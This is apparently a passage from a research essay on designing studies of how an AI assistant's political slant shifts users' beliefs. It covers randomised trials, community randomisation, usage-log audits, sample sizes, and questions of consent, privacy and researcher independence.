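A provider could randomly give users different versions of its assistant and invite them to take surveys before, during and after the trial. The main analysis would need only each person's assigned version and survey answers, so researchers would not have to read any conversations. Linking survey answers to a provider's own records has some precedent, since Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

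Such a trial measures only the difference between versions, not the effect of any slant they share. Suppose every version shifts users about 0.03 SD in the same direction, but one shifts them a tenth more than another. The trial would have to detect a difference of 0.003 SD, which takes 100 times as many people as detecting 0.03 SD. For a larger difference, the provider would have to create a version with a noticeably different slant, and auditors would have to confirm the difference before the trial began.

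Asking each participant about many topics would reduce the number of respondents needed. If each participant answered questions on ten topics, and the unexplained parts of their answers had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, detecting an average effect of 0.01 SD would take about 6,000 respondents per arm, compared with 31,400 for a single topic. But researchers who looked only at the average could miss a large effect on one topic.

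Companies could also keep a group of users on an unchanged model for a year or two to see how effects build up. However, an old model gradually falls behind, and its users may leave or do more of their work elsewhere. Any difference in beliefs might then come from the assistant's quality rather than its slant. It would be better to give both groups the same upgrades, so that their models differ only in slant, and to keep that difference constant. New users would be the most informative participants because the assistant has not yet influenced them, although many will have used a rival.

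A long trial needs fewer participants when the slant is stronger. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 0.034 SD in eight weeks. After a year of use, the shift will still be about 0.034 SD if the effect fades within weeks, but 0.10 SD or more if part of it has a half-life of six months. About 3,600 recruits per arm would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, even if half of them dropped out and earlier answers predicted only 50% of the variation. That is a little over twice the number who kept the unmodified assistant in the eight-week experiment. A slant a third as strong would require about 32,000 recruits per arm.

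### Paying people to start or stop

Researchers without access to a provider can pay people to change their habits. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, randomly assigned about 4,700 people to political creators, apolitical ones or comparison groups. It separately varied how the researchers encouraged people to pay attention, for example with a $20 quiz every two weeks.

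An experiment that paid people to give up AI would measure the effect of replacing it rather than the effect of its slant. People who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social media apps, not counting Instagram. Someone paid to give up ChatGPT might turn to Claude, and if the two have similar slants, the experiment would find little difference. People who accept such offers are also unusual. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited to the deactivation study, about 0.5% agreed to take part and were willing to leave. People who rely on an assistant at work would probably be even less willing to give it up.

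Paying non-users to start using chatbots would avoid the problem of past influence, and the X experiment suggests it might reveal more. But people who still avoid chatbots in 2026 are not typical of users, and they may stop using them as soon as the payments end.

### Releases, outages and bans

The spread of Fox News was informative because some towns had the channel for years before others. AI products usually reach a whole country much faster. If a company gives an update to randomly chosen users before everyone else, it creates a real experiment, but the experiment ends when the others get the update, often too soon for any effect to build up.

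Outages are too short to affect beliefs measurably. If someone has one relevant conversation every two months, and each conversation shifts their views by 0.03 SD, losing the assistant for a day changes their views by about 0.0005 SD on average. Detecting that would take more than 12 million people per arm. Outages are more useful for studying what people use instead of the assistant.

A national ban could last long enough to matter. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) mentions two similar events on Facebook, a temporary block on news in Australia in 2021 and a ban on news in Canada in 2023. But each ban affects only one country, where opinion also changes for other reasons. If opinion in a country typically drifts by 2 points a year relative to its neighbours, reliably detecting a half-point effect would take about 125 separate bans, however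 many people pollsters interviewed in each country.

### Randomising whole communities

A provider could assign versions of the assistant by town instead of by person. Comparing the average beliefs of all residents in each group of towns, including those who never use the assistant, would capture most of the influence people have on their neighbours. It would miss influence that crosses town boundaries, such as between friends who keep in touch online.

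People in the same town share local news and events, so each extra respondent adds less information than in an ordinary trial. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × share of unexplained variation that lies between towns

If 30% of a town's residents use the assistant and it shifts their beliefs by 0.03 SD, the town's average shifts by about 0.01 SD before any spillover. With 200 respondents per town and 1% of the variation in beliefs lying between towns, sampling by town roughly triples the required sample, so each arm needs about 94,000 respondents in 470 towns. Surveying more people in each town could not reduce the number of towns per arm below about 310.

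Such a study could not measure modest spillover. If conversations between residents added a fifth to the effect, the average would rise from 0.010 to 0.012 SD, and detecting that difference would take 25 times as many towns. But a much smaller trial could test for very large spillover. If the total effect were 5.7 times the direct one, as Jones and colleagues' figures for Facebook's 2010 voting message imply, about 15 towns per arm would be enough.

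### Audits and usage logs

The cheapest way to narrow the forecast is to audit which way an assistant leans on an issue and check usage logs for how often people ask about it. Neither step requires measuring beliefs. In the one-year forecast for an unintended slant, the top of the range is about 98 times the bottom. Knowing how often the issue comes up would reduce that ratio to about 26.

In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that gave outsiders some of this information. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only totals and descriptions of categories.

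A sample of 250,000 conversations is large enough to estimate how often a topic comes up but often too small to measure a slant. At the rate in the eight-week experiment, about 100 of those conversations would be about abortion. Reliably detecting a 55–45 tilt would require nearly 800 conversations on the topic, or a sample of about two million. Auditors can avoid this problem by using the logs to find out what people ask, then putting similar questions to the assistant as many times as they need.

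The pilot's method would also need changes before researchers could use it to study persuasion. Each project drew a separate sample from a fixed period and reported only totals, so researchers could not follow the same people over time or tell whether several conversations came from one person or several. If Claude had a political slant, it might not detect it in its own answers, so people or other models would have to check its judgements.

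### Consent, privacy and independence

Researchers can reduce the ethical risks by removing a slant instead of adding one. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content partly for this reason. They also let people withdraw and had a rule for stopping early if participants' welfare changed much more than expected. But the X experiment suggests that removing an influence may reveal less of its effect than adding it. Randomising new users between an assistant's existing version and a more balanced one would avoid this problem without making anyone's assistant more slanted.

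Telling participants about the study protects them but may change the result, as the consent form in the eight-week experiment may have done. One solution is to tell people that their assistant may differ in how it discusses public issues, without saying which issues or in which direction, and to explain everything afterwards.

Community trials are harder to justify because they affect people who never agreed to take part. If the 470 towns in one arm had 20,000 residents each, a shift of 0.01 SD would change about 38,000 answers on an evenly split question. If that question were on a ballot, the study could decide the result. The same shift in an ordinary trial with 39,000 people in the slanted arm would change about 160 answers.

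The pilot protected privacy fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the protections made the work slow. Researchers had to test their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. A study that followed individuals for a year would need stronger safeguards, because a long record is easier to trace to a person.

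Outside researchers also need some control over what they study. Anthropic could review the pilot's results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say over the findings. Meta's academic partners had similar freedom. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored that project, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. A provider could also set the agenda by permitting experiments only on topics where it expected to find no effect. It would help if outsiders chose the topics and published the full plan before the trial began.

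### Results that would change the forecast

The table lists findings that would move the forecast towards a large total or a negligible one.

| Evidence | Towards a large total | Towards a negligible total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of several assistants | The same tilt on many issues | Small tilts in different directions |
| Usage logs | A typical user raises the issue every two months or more | A typical user raises it less than once in four years |
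| Year-long trial | Users move by 0.10 SD or more, and the effect is still growing | The confidence interval excludes anything above 0.02 SD |
| Survey six months after the slant ends | At least half of the effect remains | The effect has gone, in a study that could have detected a quarter of it |
| Community trial | Non-users move nearly as much as users | Non-users do not measurably move |

The year-long trial would be the most informative. If 30% of adults use the assistant, an effect of 0.10 SD on users would shift the population by about 1.2 percentage points, and the shift would keep growing if the effect had not levelled off by the end of the trial. An upper limit of 0.02 SD would mean a shift of less than a quarter of a point, not counting any spillover. Establishing that limit would take about 20,000 recruits per arm if half dropped out, and any large provider could recruit that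 many.

A null result from another eight-week trial should change the forecast much less. If the standard error were again 0.018 SD, an estimate of zero would still be consistent with an effect of up to 0.035 SD, about what Velez and colleagues found. The follow-up survey they cancelled would have been more useful than a repeat of their experiment, because it could have shown how much of the larger, overt effect had lasted.
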